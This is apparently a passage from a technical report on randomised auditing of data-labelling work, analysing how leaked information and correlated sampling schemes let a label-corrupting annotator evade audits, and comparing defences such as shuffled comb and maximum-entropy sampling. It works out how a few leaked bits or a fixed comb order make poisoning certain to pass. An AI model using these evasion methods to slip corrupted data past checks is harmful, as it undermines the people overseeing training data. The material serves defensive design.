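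Against an attacker with *k* observations, the defender can audit the important group slightly more often than the other, with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√(*k* + 1)). About 16% of the time, an unrepresentative sample makes this group look no better protected than the other, so the attacker strikes it even though its true audit rate is above 50%. This mistake gains the defender about 0.16/√(*k* + 1), which is 0.016 after 100 draws and 0.0016 after 10,000. No provable limit can therefore shrink faster than 1/√*k*. However, these gains are more than 30 times smaller than the limits in the table for ten audits, so the worst possible gap could lie anywhere in a wide range.

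The defender can gain far more by bluffing when the attacker has seen very few draws. The idea behind Theorem 3 is easiest to see when the attacker has seen two. The defender prepares four lists and assigns each of six targets to a different pair of them, so that every list contains three targets. Each day the defender audits one list at random, which gives every target an audit rate of 50%. If the attacker has seen lists 1 and 2, the target on lists 3 and 4 has not appeared, and the attacker wrongly concludes that the defender never audits it. Whatever two draws the attacker sees, at least one target looks safe, but the defender catches a strike on it half the time.

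If the defender gains 1 from a catch and 0 otherwise, the advantage over the lazy policy can get arbitrarily close to 1/2. However, the number of audits the construction needs per draw rises quickly with the number of observations the attacker has, from 3 for two observations to 126 for five and 92,378 for ten.

With 100 audits and 1,000 labels, the trap works against an attacker who has seen up to four draws. The defender needs 70 labels that are slightly more tempting than the rest, arranged in eight overlapping lists of 35. The defender audits one list per draw and can spread the other 65 audits over the remaining 930 labels, a rate of 7%. An attacker who has seen four draws and wants to corrupt one label picks one of the 70, and the defender catches it half the time, compared with 10% of the time under equal rates. An attacker who knows the rates picks one of the 930 and faces a 7% risk,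 which is lower than under equal rates. The trap is also a poor defence against the annotator with 30 corrupted labels, because after four different lists only one of the 70 labels still looks safe, and the other 29 corrupted labels have to go elsewhere.

Theorem 1 bounds the difference between the two worlds, but Blum and colleagues show that it can't be turned into a bound on their ratio. In their example, the defender has one audit, gains 1 if it catches the attacker and loses 1/(*n* − 1) if it doesn't, where *n* is the number of targets. Auditing all targets equally earns exactly 0. With 1,000 targets and an attacker who has made nine observations, the defender can earn about 0.1 by spreading the audits over only ten targets, which makes the ratio infinite even though the difference is small.

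### When the defender wants the rates known

A maximin policy keeps its guarantee in general-sum games, but it may be a poor choice. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives an example with one audit and three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching a strike on the first, second or third target, and 0 otherwise. The maximin policy audits them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which gives the defender an expected gain of 6/11, about 0.55, wherever the attacker strikes. If the defender instead audits each target with probability almost exactly 1/3, but slightly less on the third, an attacker who knows the rates strikes the third target and the defender's expected gain is almost 1. This works only if the attacker knows the rates, because one who strikes the first target by mistake leaves the defender with about 0.33.

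Blum and colleagues end with a game in which planning for full knowledge fails badly for this reason. The defender again has one audit. Targets 1 and 2 each give the attacker 1 if unaudited and 0 if audited, and nothing else is worth attacking. The defender's payoffs are different:

| | Audited | Unaudited |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if the attacker strikes target 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Defender's payoff if the attacker strikes target 2 | 0 | −1 |

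The defender would much rather be attacked at target 1 than at target 2. A defender who assumes the attacker knows the audit rates audits each target half the time and relies on the usual convention that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers. The defender's expected payoff is then 0.5. But an attacker who makes an odd number *k* of observations never sees the two targets audited equally often. Half the time, target 2 looks safer to attack and the defender's expected payoff is −0.5, so the average is 0 however large *k* is.

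The defender can repair this by moving off the boundary, as Muthukumar and Sahai recommend, and auditing target 1 slightly less than target 2. (Blum and colleagues print this adjustment in reverse, which would send the attacker to target 2.) With 99 observations, rates of 40% and 60% give the defender about 0.38. At equal rates, the attacker expects 0.5 from either target, and so gains nothing from knowing the rates exactly, while the defender stands to lose 0.5 if the attacker knows them only approximately.

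Relying on ties is risky even when everyone knows the rates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) drops the assumption that people break ties in the auditor's favour. In its model, the auditor announces the rates, and the people being audited then settle on whichever behaviour is worst for the auditor among those that serve their own interests. In one example, half of all applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and an applicant who falsely claims the larger sum pays a penalty of 4 if audited. At an audit rate *p* for large claims, a false claim brings 2 − 4*p* on average and an honest one brings 1, so the two are equal when *p* is 25%. Under the paper's assumed costs and benefits, the auditor's payoff is 0.25 at exactly 25% and almost 1.875 just above it. No rate is best, because any rate above 25% deters false claims, and a slightly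 lower one would deter them with fewer audits. The paper's algorithm therefore adds a small margin to the rates.

A defender can also reveal the average rates and hide how they vary. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) describes a police station that has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. The station loses 12 if an attack on district A or B meets no patrol, and 2 if an attack on district C does. If the attacker knows how many patrols are out, the station's best expected result is −6 with one patrol and −1.5 with two. If the station hides the number, it can send one patrol to A and one to B on two-patrol days and leave C empty. The attacker, unable to tell which days those are, still expects to gain 3 from attacking A or B but only 2 from attacking C, and so attacks A or B. That attack always fails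 on two-patrol days, which improves the station's result on those days from −1.5 to 0 without making it worse on the others.

Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games this kind of secrecy never leaves the defender worse off than public commitment. They then change one payoff, so that catching an attacker in C is worth 8 to the station. On two-patrol days, the station now gets 0.5 by revealing both patrols and still gets 0 by hiding one. A developer whose reviewing capacity varies from week to week faces a similar choice. If annotators want to damage the model, the game is close to zero-sum, so the developer has good reason to hide which weeks have more reviewers. But announcing the extra reviewers may prevent bad labels from annotators who only want to save time.

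## How much does each leaked bit about the actual selection cost the defender?

An attacker who learns the audit rates can't push the defender below the maximin guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the actual selection staying secret. Alon, Emek and colleagues worked out how quickly the defender's position worsens as facts about the selection leak, in *Adversarial Leakage in Games* (2010).

The game is zero-sum, and the defender gets 1 for stopping the attack and 0 for failing. The value of the game, *q*, is the best chance of success the defender can guarantee when nothing leaks. If the defender rechecks 100 of 1,000 equally valuable labels and the attacker corrupts one, *q* is 0.1.

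The leak consists of *b* bits, each of which is the answer to a yes/no question about the draw. The attacker may ask anything, from "Is label 417 on the list?" to "Are more than half of the listed labels from new annotators?" In what Alon and colleagues call the strong model, the game has four steps:

1. The defender chooses an audit policy.
2. The attacker, who knows the policy, chooses *b* questions.
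3. The defender draws a list.
4. The attacker learns the answers and strikes.

This attacker is a Stackelberg attacker who also knows *b* facts about the actual selection. In the weak model, the attacker chooses the questions first, and the defender knows them before choosing a policy.

### One bit can square the defender's chances

When the defender audits 100 of 1,000 labels, the answer to one yes-or-no question lets an attacker who corrupts a single label cut the chance of being caught from 10% to just under 1%. The attacker asks whether label 1 is on the audit list, then corrupts label 1 if it isn't and label 2 if it is. The defender catches the attacker only when both labels are on the list, which happens with probability 0.1 × 99/999.

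Two bits can encode four answers, so the attacker can put four labels in order and learn which is the first one missing from the list. The defender then succeeds only if all four are on the list, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. With *b* bits, the attacker can do this with 2^*b* labels.

Alon and colleagues prove that no policy escapes this. In any game of value *q*, the defender's chance of success after *b* bits is at most *q*^(2^*b*):

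1. Whatever policy the defender chooses, some target has an audit rate of at most *q*. Otherwise the policy would guarantee more than the value of the game. Call this target A.
2. Now consider only the lists that contain A. Drawing from these lists alone is also a policy, so some target B is on at most a share *q* of them. The chance that a list contains both A and B is therefore at most *q* × *q*.
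3. Repeating this step gives the attacker 2^*b* targets, and the chance that a list contains all of them is at most *q*^(2^*b*).
4. The *b* answers are just enough to tell the attacker which of these targets is the first one missing from the list.

Under the same bound, to keep a 10% chance of catching one corrupted label, the defender would have to recheck about 32% of all labels if one bit leaks, 56% if two leak and 75% if three leak. Kim and colleagues reason that a policy robust under partial leakage is likely to be robust in milder settings too, but against a single corrupted label, no policy that audits 100 of 1,000 equally valuable labels is robust to even one well-chosen leaked bit.

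### What the maximin policy keeps

A defender who starts close to certain success loses much less at first. If the attacker gets through with probability ε when nothing leaks, the value is *q* = 1 − ε. Under the maximin policy, each target is missing from the list with probability at most ε. The attacker sees one of 2^*b* possible combinations of answers and so has at most 2^*b* planned targets. The chance that at least one of them is missing from the list is at most 2^*b* × ε, so the defender succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2^*b*ε.

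The two bounds together give these ranges for the defender's chance of success:

| Bits leaked | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 to 0.81 | at most 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.66 | at most 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.20 to 0.43 | at most 0.00000001 |
| 4 | at most 0.19 | practically 0 |

Where a game falls within the range depends on how the defender chooses which labels to audit. Suppose the defender audits nine labels out of ten and picks the one to skip at random. One leaked bit then leaves the defender with exactly 0.80, because the attacker can name two labels and the skipped label is one of them 20% of the time. If the defender instead audits each label independently with probability 90%, both named labels are audited 81% of the time.

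For values close to 1, the defender's chance falls slowly at first, then drops sharply within a few bits. Emek (2009), in a talk on *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, stated that the chance is at least 1/2 as long as *b* is at most log₂(1/ε) − 1, and below 2% once *b* reaches log₂(1/ε) + 2. If one attack in 1,000 gets through without a leak, ε is 0.001 and log₂(1/ε) is about 10. The defender still succeeds at least 74% of the time after eight leaked bits, but less than 2% of the time after 12.

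When *q* is not close to 1, one leaked bit may remove all the protection the maximin policy provides. At *q* = 1/2, the guarantee after one bit is 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0, and Alon and colleagues describe a game with 14 targets in which the defender's chance does fall to zero. The defender has nine possible lists. Two contain seven targets each and divide the 14 between them. The other seven contain six each, arranged so that every target is on three of these lists and every pair of targets appears together on at least one.

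The maximin policy chooses between the two long lists by coin toss and succeeds half the time, but never succeeds if the attacker learns the one bit that identifies the chosen list. Drawing at random from the seven short lists succeeds 3/7 of the time (43%) without a leak and 1/7 of the time (14%) after a one-bit leak. The short lists do better on average if the bit leaks more than one time in three.

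### When the attack becomes certain

Seven bits, or yes/no answers, are enough for an attacker to be certain of finding a safe label. Any 101 labels must include at least one that is not on the list of 100, and seven bits can identify one label out of 128. Identifying the whole list, out of about 10^139 possible lists, would take 465 bits.

Alon and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the defender has *m* possible lists and *q*^(2^*b*) is less than 1/*m*, the defender's chance of success is exactly zero. This is because a defender who draws all *m* lists with equal probability succeeds with a probability that is a whole multiple of 1/*m*. The only such multiple below 1/*m* is zero, so the attacker's questions must lead to a safe target on every list. The same questions therefore work against every policy, including one chosen after the defender has seen them.

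For a fixed *q*, the number of bits this requires grows only as log log *m*. In the example, the general formula gives eight bits, one more than the attacker needs. Squaring the number of possible lists would raise the formula's result to nine. A more complicated draw therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who can choose which facts to learn.

### When the defender knows what will leak

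The defender is often much better off in the weak model. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker's only source is an informant who will see whether label 1 is on the list. The defender can put label 1 on every list and spread the other 99 audits at random over the remaining 999 labels. The informant's report is then always the same, and the defender's chance of catching one corrupted label falls only from 10% to 9.9%, compared with a fall to 1% from one leaked bit in the strong model.

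The same approach works for any questions the defender knows in advance. For each possible combination of answers, the defender finds the best policy that uses only lists producing those answers, then plays the best of these policies. The attacker already knows the answers, so learns nothing from them. Alon and colleagues prove that in some large games this keeps the defender's chance close to *q* until the number of bits is within a constant of log log *m*. A few more bits then reduce it to zero.

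The defender has this advantage only if the attacker's questions are predictable. If the attacker can choose them at random, the weak model gives the defender no more than the strong model does. For example, an attacker might pick two labels at random, ask about the first and use the second as a fallback. The chance that any given list of 100 labels contains both is just under 1%, so no choice of lists helps the defender. It is therefore much easier to design around a known weak point, such as a dashboard that always shows the same column, than around an insider who can look up anything.

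### Computing the best policy

When all labels are equally valuable and the defender can choose any 100 of them, drawing the list uniformly at random is, by symmetry, the best policy however many bits leak. Otherwise, the defender has to search for a policy.

Alon and colleagues show that this search is tractable in theory when *b* is fixed. An attacker with *b* bits uses at most 2^*b* different targets, so the defender only has to check each policy against every group of that size. With 1,000 labels, there are about 500,000 pairs to check for one bit, 41 billion groups of four for two bits, and more than 10^19 groups of eight for three bits. If *b* is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Even approximating the defender's best result within any factor is NP-hard.

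The method for fixed *b* also assumes that the defender can write out every possible list, which is impossible when there are 10^139 of them. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid listing them all by working with the probabilities that pairs of targets are audited together. They found that the key step is NP-hard even when only one target leaks its status at a time, but tractable if the leak can come from only a few known targets.

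### Thirty corrupted labels need more than one bit

The drop from 10% to 1% applies to an attacker who corrupts a single label. The annotator in the running example has to get 30 corrupted labels past the audit, so one safe label helps little.

The theorems still apply if the whole set of 30 labels counts as one target. The defender succeeds if at least one of them is on the list, which happens about 96% of the time when the draw is 100 labels out of 1,000. So *q* is 0.96 and ε is 0.04, and the bounds give the following chances that all 30 get through when the annotator chooses the questions as well as possible:

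| Bits leaked | Chance that all 30 pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 15% to 16% |
| 3 | 28% to 32% |
| 4 | 48% to 65% |
| 5 | at least 73% |
| 6 | at least 92% |
| 7 | at least 99% |

An annotator with five leaked bits can divide 960 of the labels into 32 blocks of 30 and use the bits to learn which block, if any, the defender will not audit. Each block has only a 4% chance of going unaudited, but at least one of the 32 usually does. With thirteen bits, the annotator is certain to succeed.

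Auditing more also helps more here than it does against a single corrupted label. Doubling the audit rate to 20% lowers the chance that all 30 pass to about 0.1% without a leak. Five leaked bits can multiply that chance by at most 32, which brings it back to roughly the original 4%. As before, this assumes that the defender discards or rechecks all of an annotator's work after catching one corrupted label.

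Answers to questions this good are hard to get, because someone would have to check the complete list against the annotator's own choice of blocks. A more realistic leak reveals whether a single label is on the list. If each label has an independent 10% chance of audit, learning this about label 1 raises the chance that all 30 pass from 4.2% to only 4.7%. To get a better than even chance, the annotator would have to find 24 safe labels and gamble on the other six, which takes about 27 single-label questions on average. These figures assume that knowing about one label reveals nothing about the rest, which is not true of every draw.

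Leaked facts may also be wrong. In *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) studied a follower who knows the leader's policy and sees a noisy signal of the leader's actual move. They prove that the leader's result lies between what it would be if the follower had no signal and what it would be if the follower saw the move perfectly. Suppose a tip about whether label 1 is on the list is right 80% of the time. An attacker who corrupts label 1 if the tip is "no" and label 2 if it is "yes" has a 4.6% chance of being caught, compared with 10% without a tip and 1% with a perfect one.

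### Leaks of the random numbers

A leak can also occur one step earlier, in the random numbers the defender uses to produce the list. In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, Valizadeh and Gohari (2017) analysed repeated zero-sum games in which one player can randomise only with a limited source of random numbers, part of which the opponent sees. They prove that the average payoff this player can guarantee in the long run depends on how much randomness stays hidden from the opponent, whether or not the player knows which part leaked.

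Suppose a defender audits one of four batches each day. Choosing a batch at random takes two random bits. If the source supplies three bits a day and one leaks, two remain hidden, and the defender can still catch a daily attack 25% of the time. If the source supplies two bits and one leaks, the guaranteed catch rate halves to 12.5%. The defender can achieve that rate by saving hidden bits and choosing at random every other day.

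A leaked bit about the finished selection would do far more damage than a leaked bit of the random numbers used to make it. The attacker could name two batches and learn which is safe, and the defender would never catch anyone. The random numbers are less sensitive because the defender can scramble them before use, so an attacker who sees part of them learns almost nothing about the selection.

### Measuring a leak by its use

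The size of a leak in bits is a poor guide to the harm it does unless the attacker chose the bits. Suppose the whole list of 100 labels appears on a shared screen one day in eight. Averaged over all days, this leak carries about 58 bits of information by Shannon's standard measure. Yet an attacker who corrupts one label on an arbitrary day still faces an 8.75% risk, compared with 10% if nothing leaks and 1% after a single well-chosen bit. (An attacker who can wait for a day when the list is visible faces no risk at all.)

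For a password, an occasional complete leak would be worse than a constant partial one. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, repeat an example by Smith that compares two leaks of a 64-bit password. One reveals the entire password one time in eight, which averages about 8.2 bits. The other always reveals the first nine bits. The second leak is larger by Shannon's measure, but it gives the attacker only a 1 in 2^55 chance of guessing the password, compared with at least 1 in 8 for the first.

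Issa and colleagues propose a measure called maximal leakage. If a leak has a maximal leakage of ℓ bits, it multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing any fact that depends on the secret by at most 2^ℓ. They show that the same limit holds when the attacker wants to maximise some other gain. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a closely related result, the "miracle" theorem. Since *b* yes/no answers have a maximal leakage of at most *b* bits, they raise the attacker's chance from ε to at most 2^*b*ε, which is another way to derive the maximin guarantee. This bound holds even when the answers are unreliable.

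Maximal leakage is a worst case over every aim an attacker could have, so it can greatly overstate the danger from an attacker with one particular aim. The list on the shared screen has a maximal leakage of about 461 bits, which is the right figure for an attacker trying to name all 100 labels but irrelevant for one who needs a single safe label.

*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) measures leakage in a way that depends on the attacker's goal. A secret's vulnerability is how useful the attacker's knowledge of it is, for example the chance that an attack succeeds. Leakage is the increase in average vulnerability after the attacker sees what the system reveals, expressed as a difference or a ratio. The best one-bit leak raises a single corrupted label's chance of passing the audit from 90% to 99%, a difference of nine percentage points and a ratio of 1.1.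 With 30 corrupted labels, it raises the chance that they all pass from 4% to 8%, a smaller difference of four points but a larger ratio of 2.

In information leakage games, the payoff is the leakage itself. The attacker tries to extract as much useful information as possible, and the defender tries to limit it by choosing at random between different ways of running the system. If the attacker can't see which one was chosen, the leakage can be lower than the average across the options. An extended version of *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two oracles, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. Either is perfectly informative to someone who knows which one is answering, but if a hidden coin toss decides, the reply reveals nothing. A defender in a leakage game can therefore make the leak itself less useful, whereas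 the defender in Alon and colleagues' game has to accept *b* leaked bits as given.

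## Why can seeing one audit reveal the others?

When a defender always rechecks exactly 100 labels out of 1,000, the audits depend on one another. If label 1 is audited, only 99 audits remain for the other 999 labels, so their average audit rate falls from 10% to about 9.9%. If label 1 is not audited, their average rate rises to about 10.01%.

*Exact and approximation formulas for second-order inclusion probabilities in randomized systematic sampling* (van Berkel and Vondenhoff, 2026) states a general form of this rule from survey statistics. Suppose the defender draws exactly *k* items, and a given item has audit rate *p*. The probabilities of drawing that item together with each of the others add up to (*k* − 1) × *p*. Once an attacker sees the item on the list, the other items' rates are these probabilities divided by *p*, so they add up to *k* − 1. They added up to *k* − *p* before, so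 seeing the item lowers their total by 1 − *p*.

For a label with a 10% audit rate, the total drop is 0.9. A simple random draw spreads this drop evenly over the other 999 labels, so an attacker who sees one audit learns almost nothing about any of them. Other ways of drawing keep every audit rate at 10% but make some labels almost certain to appear together and others certain not to. An attacker can then infer most of the list from one audit.

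Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018) call this the curse of correlation in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, and prove that a defender who always uses every audit can't escape it completely. Whenever an attacker learns whether an item is audited, and that item's audit rate is neither 0% nor 100%, their uncertainty about the other items falls on average.

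A defender can avoid the correlation by deciding independently whether to audit each label, but then the number of audits varies. Tillé and Wilhelm describe this trade-off for surveys in *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016). With 1,000 labels a day and a 10% audit rate, the defender would do between about 81 and 119 audits on 95% of days.

### Four annotators and two rechecks

The effect is easiest to see with a small budget. Suppose the targets in the four-target game from Xu and colleagues (2015) are annotators, as in Kim and colleagues' proposal. Each annotator hands in one batch, the defender can recheck two batches, and the attacker can corrupt one. As before, the defender gets 1 for catching a corrupted batch from annotator 1 or 2 and −2 for missing it. For annotators 3 and 4, the defender gets 2 for a catch and −1 for a miss. If the defender rechecks the four annotators at the maximin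 rates of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, its expected result is 0 as long as nothing leaks.

Now suppose the attacker always finds out whether annotator 1 is on the day's list, perhaps because the labelling tool locks a batch when a reviewer opens it. The defender's result then depends on which pairs make up the draw.

The simplest way to produce these rates is to recheck annotators 1 and 2 together with probability 2/3, and annotators 3 and 4 together otherwise. If annotator 1 is on the list, the attacker knows that 3 and 4 are not and corrupts one of their batches, so the defender loses 1. If annotator 1 is not on the list, the attacker corrupts annotator 1's batch and the defender loses 2. The defender's average payoff is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−2) = −4/3.

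The defender can keep the same four rates but use all six pairs:

| Pair on the list | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10/27 |
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4 | 4/27 each |
| 3 and 4 | 1/27 |

If annotator 1 is on the list, annotator 2 is also on it with probability 5/9, and annotators 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The defender now loses 1/3 on average, whichever of the other three batches the attacker corrupts. The defender's overall expected payoff is 2/3 × (−1/3) + 1/3 × (−2) = −8/9.

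Two-thirds of a point of that loss would remain even if the audits were independent, because one day in three the attacker learns that annotator 1 is not on the list and corrupts annotator 1's batch without inferring anything about the others. Correlation adds another 2/3 of a point when the defender uses only two pairs, but 2/9 when the defender uses all six. No draw with these rates can do better than −8/9, because the other three batches are already equally attractive to the attacker whenever annotator 1 is on the list.

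To reduce the direct loss, the defender has to change the rates. The best policy against this leak always rechecks annotator 1 and one other at random, choosing annotator 2 with probability 5/9 and annotators 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The attacker then gains nothing from information about annotator 1, and the defender's result is −1/3.

This tailored policy also gets −1/3 when nothing leaks, which is worse than the six-pair draw. A defender choosing between the two should prefer the tailored policy only if annotator 1's status leaks on more than three days in eight. If annotator 2's status leaks instead, the tailored policy gets −13/9, which is worse than even the two-pair draw.

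### Comb sampling

Many security systems compute the audit rates first and then need a way to turn them into lists. A common method is comb sampling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, a paper on placing police checkpoints in a road network. It works as follows:

1. Set up one bucket of height 1 for each audit.
2. Turn each item into a block whose height is its audit rate, and stack the blocks in the buckets in a fixed order. If a block doesn't fit, put the remainder at the bottom of the next bucket.
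3. Choose a height between 0 and 1 at random and draw a horizontal line through all the buckets at that height.
4. Audit every item whose block the line crosses.

The line crosses each bucket once, so the list always has the right length. An item with a 30% rate occupies 30% of the possible heights, so it appears on the list 30% of the time.

The list changes only when the line crosses a boundary between two blocks. Since *n* items create at most *n* boundaries, Xu and colleagues conclude that comb sampling can produce at most *n* + 1 different lists. Survey statisticians call this procedure systematic sampling and have used it with unequal rates since 1949. *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (Hasler, Eustache and Tillé, 2026) gives a maximum of *n*, because the last boundary always coincides with the top of a bucket.

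In the four-annotator game, stacking the blocks in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 produces exactly the two-pair draw. Every other order also gives the defender −4/3 when one annotator's status leaks.

In the running example, with 1,000 labels and an audit rate of 10%, each bucket holds ten labels, and the line crosses the same position in every bucket. Comb sampling therefore has only ten possible lists, each containing every tenth label. An attacker who sees label 17 on the list knows that the other 99 are labels 7, 27, 37 and so on, and that the remaining 900 labels are safe. An attacker who sees that label 17 is not on the list knows that all 100 labels ending in 7 are safe, which is more than enough for the 30 corrupted ones. Either way, observing one label makes the attack certain to succeed. With a simple random draw, the same observation raises the chance of success only from about 4% to slightly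 under 5%.

An annotator who knows the order of the labels can corrupt 30 whose numbers all end in 7, even without seeing any audits that day. All 30 then pass 90% of the time, as they would if the defender rechecked either all of an annotator's labels or none.

### Shuffling the comb

Xu and colleagues propose a simple repair called uniform comb sampling, which shuffles the items before every draw and then uses the comb as before. Shuffling doesn't change the audit rates, because they don't depend on the order of the blocks, but it makes the number of possible lists enormous. If all 1,000 labels have the same rate, every list of 100 is equally likely.

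The method is much easier to use than to analyse. National statistical offices also use it, under the name randomised systematic sampling, and van Berkel and Vondenhoff study how often two given items appear together in a sample. The number of terms in their exact general formula doubles with each additional item, so they use approximations for large populations. They quote one from the statistician Jaroslav Hájek that comes from a related way of drawing fixed-size samples. If a defender audits 500 labels at a rate of 2% and 500 at 18%, this approximation implies that seeing one 18% label on the list lowers the rate for another 18% label only to about 17.9%.

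### Maximum-entropy sampling

Shuffling produces many lists, but not necessarily with the least predictable probabilities. Maximum-entropy sampling chooses the probabilities that have the highest entropy while still producing the planned audit rates. Entropy is a standard measure of unpredictability, equal to the sum of −θ ln θ over all possible lists, where θ is the probability of a list. It rises when the probabilities are spread over more lists and more evenly.

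With 1,000 labels, there are too many possible lists to write down, but the solution has a simple form. Each item gets a weight, and a list's probability is proportional to the product of its items' weights. In the four-annotator game, the weights are about 2.73 for annotators 1 and 2 and 1 for annotators 3 and 4. This gives a probability of 38% for the pair 1 and 2, 14% for each mixed pair and 5% for the pair 3 and 4.

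Xu and colleagues' algorithm has three stages:

1. Find the weights that produce the planned audit rates. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve quickly.
2. Build a table in which *T*(*i*, *j*) is the total weight of all lists of *i* items from the first *j*. Each entry comes from two earlier ones: *T*(*i*, *j*) = *T*(*i*, *j* − 1) + (weight of *j*) × *T*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1).
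3. Go through the items from last to first. With *i* audits left to assign, put item *j* on the list with probability (weight of *j*) × *T*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) / *T*(*i*, *j*).

In the example, the algorithm starts with annotator 4, whom it includes with probability 1/3. It then includes annotator 3 with probability 15% if annotator 4 is on the list and 42% if not. For 100 audits of 1,000 labels, the table has about 100,000 entries, compared with about 10^139 possible lists.

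Survey statisticians call this conditional Poisson sampling, and Tillé and Wilhelm recommend drawing samples "as random as possible" for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as more reliable error estimates. The paper *Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property* (2025) proves that the maximum-entropy draw has a strong form of negative dependence. Seeing one item on the list therefore never makes another more likely to be there, and the chance that several items all escape is no higher than under independent audits. For 30 labels at a 10% audit rate, that limit is about 4%, so an annotator can't find a group of labels that tend to escape together, as they could with the fixed comb.

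The table gives the defender's expected result with each method in the four-annotator game.

| How the defender draws the pair | Nothing leaks | Annotator 1's status leaks | Another annotator's status leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comb sampling in a fixed order | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Uniform comb sampling | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Maximum-entropy sampling | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| The six-pair draw | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
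| The policy tailored to annotator 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 or −1.22 |

Maximum-entropy sampling does nearly as well as any draw with these rates can. It does no harm when there is no leak, because it leaves the audit rates unchanged, but for the same reason it can't remove the direct loss of 2/3. This also explains why even a simple random draw does so badly against one well-chosen bit in Alon and colleagues' model. The attacker gains by avoiding a label known to be on the list, and correlation plays almost no part.

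A defender who also uses audits to estimate the overall error rate has a reason to prefer fewer lists. Statisticians want balanced samples, which match the whole population on known characteristics such as topic or length. Hasler and colleagues show that the most balanced design for given audit rates never needs more than *n* lists. A defender who used such a design would get good estimates but make the audits easier to infer. The conflict isn't always severe. Tillé and Wilhelm point out that a very large number of samples can remain even after several restrictions.

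### Why the best policy is hard to find

The tailored policy was easy to find for four annotators. In general, the defender needs to know how often each pair of items should appear together. In the step that Xu and colleagues found to be NP-hard, every pair of items has a score, and the defender must find the *k* items whose pairs have the highest total score. If linked pairs score 1 and all others 0, this means finding the *k* members of a network with the most links between them, a well-known NP-hard problem.

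The task becomes manageable if only a few items can leak, because the defender then has to consider only the pairs that include one of them. For example, if five annotators sit near the reviewers and might see their own status, at most 32 combinations of those five could be on the list. For each combination, the defender fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring of the other annotators, then keeps the best list overall.

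Xu and colleagues also tested a shortcut that picks items one after another, with probabilities proportional to their planned rates, and skips any item already picked. This weakens the correlation but doesn't reproduce the planned rates exactly. Every item is still picked at 63% or more of its planned rate, but some protection is lost even when no information leaks.

### What the methods save in simulations

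Xu and colleagues compared the methods on payoffs from the checkpoint system at Los Angeles airport and on random zero-sum games with 20 targets and 10 audits. At most one target's status leaked, and the total probability of a leak ranged from 0 to 1. The leaking target was random in one version of the test, and the attacker chose it in another.

The traditional method, which uses comb sampling, lost a lot when a target leaked. The optimal leakage-aware policy reduced this loss by about half in the simulated games and by about 35% on the airport data. When only five targets could leak, the optimal policy came close to the result without any leak.

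Maximum-entropy sampling and uniform comb sampling performed almost identically, and both were nearly optimal when any target might leak. The optimal policy was clearly better only when the defender could narrow the leak down to a few targets. The shortcut with inexact rates began to beat the traditional method when the leak probability reached 30% to 40%.

These results favour shuffling for a defender who doesn't know where leaks will come from, since it takes one extra line of code and performs about as well as the alternatives. However, the attacker in these games sees only one target before striking one other. For an annotator with 30 corrupted labels, the fixed comb would be even worse than the results suggest, because it audits or skips whole groups of labels together.

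### An observation in the morning, an attack in the afternoon

Audits at different times can also be correlated. Xu and colleagues (2018) describe a conservation area with four cells, which two rangers patrol in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. At each of these times, every cell has a 30% to 70% chance of being patrolled, so none looks safe to a poacher who knows only these rates.

The rangers produce the rates by choosing one of three plans for the whole day. Suppose a poacher checks the top-left cell in the morning. If a ranger is there, the rangers must be following plan 3, which leaves two particular cells empty in the afternoon. If no ranger is there, they are following plan 1 or plan 2, and both leave the bottom-left cell empty in the afternoon. Either way, the poacher finds an unguarded cell. The poacher needs to know which cells each plan covers, but not how often the rangers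 use each plan.

If the defender knew exactly what the poacher could see, the best response would be a policy fitted to that leak. Xu and colleagues give three reasons to prefer maximum entropy:

- The defender rarely knows which target is leaking, and one who did know could often stop the leak directly.
- A fitted policy takes too long to compute. With nine cells, nine time periods and two patrollers, the full game has around 10^20 situations to distinguish, while their maximum-entropy method takes a few seconds.
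- An attacker can manipulate a fitted policy by spreading a false rumour about which target leaks, which draws protection away from the others.

In the four-annotator game, an attacker could benefit from a false rumour of a leak. If the defender wrongly believes that annotator 1's status leaks, the tailored policy raises annotator 1's audit rate from 2/3 to 1 and lowers everyone else's. The attacker then gains 1/3 on average.

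Xu and colleagues tested this in random zero-sum games with 20 targets and six patrollers. The fitted policy beat maximum entropy only when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. It did worse when the defender knew only roughly which target leaked, and when the attacker had invented the leak.

In larger patrol simulations, the attacker watched some cells at the start of the day and struck at the end. With nine cells and nine time periods, maximum-entropy patrols kept the attacker's payoff close to what it would have been without a leak, even when the attacker watched six of the nine cells. This was partly because of the delay, as what the attacker saw in the first period became less useful for predicting where the patrollers would be later. A defender who draws a whole day's audit list at once doesn't get this benefit, because what an attacker learns about the list in the morning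 is still true in the evening.

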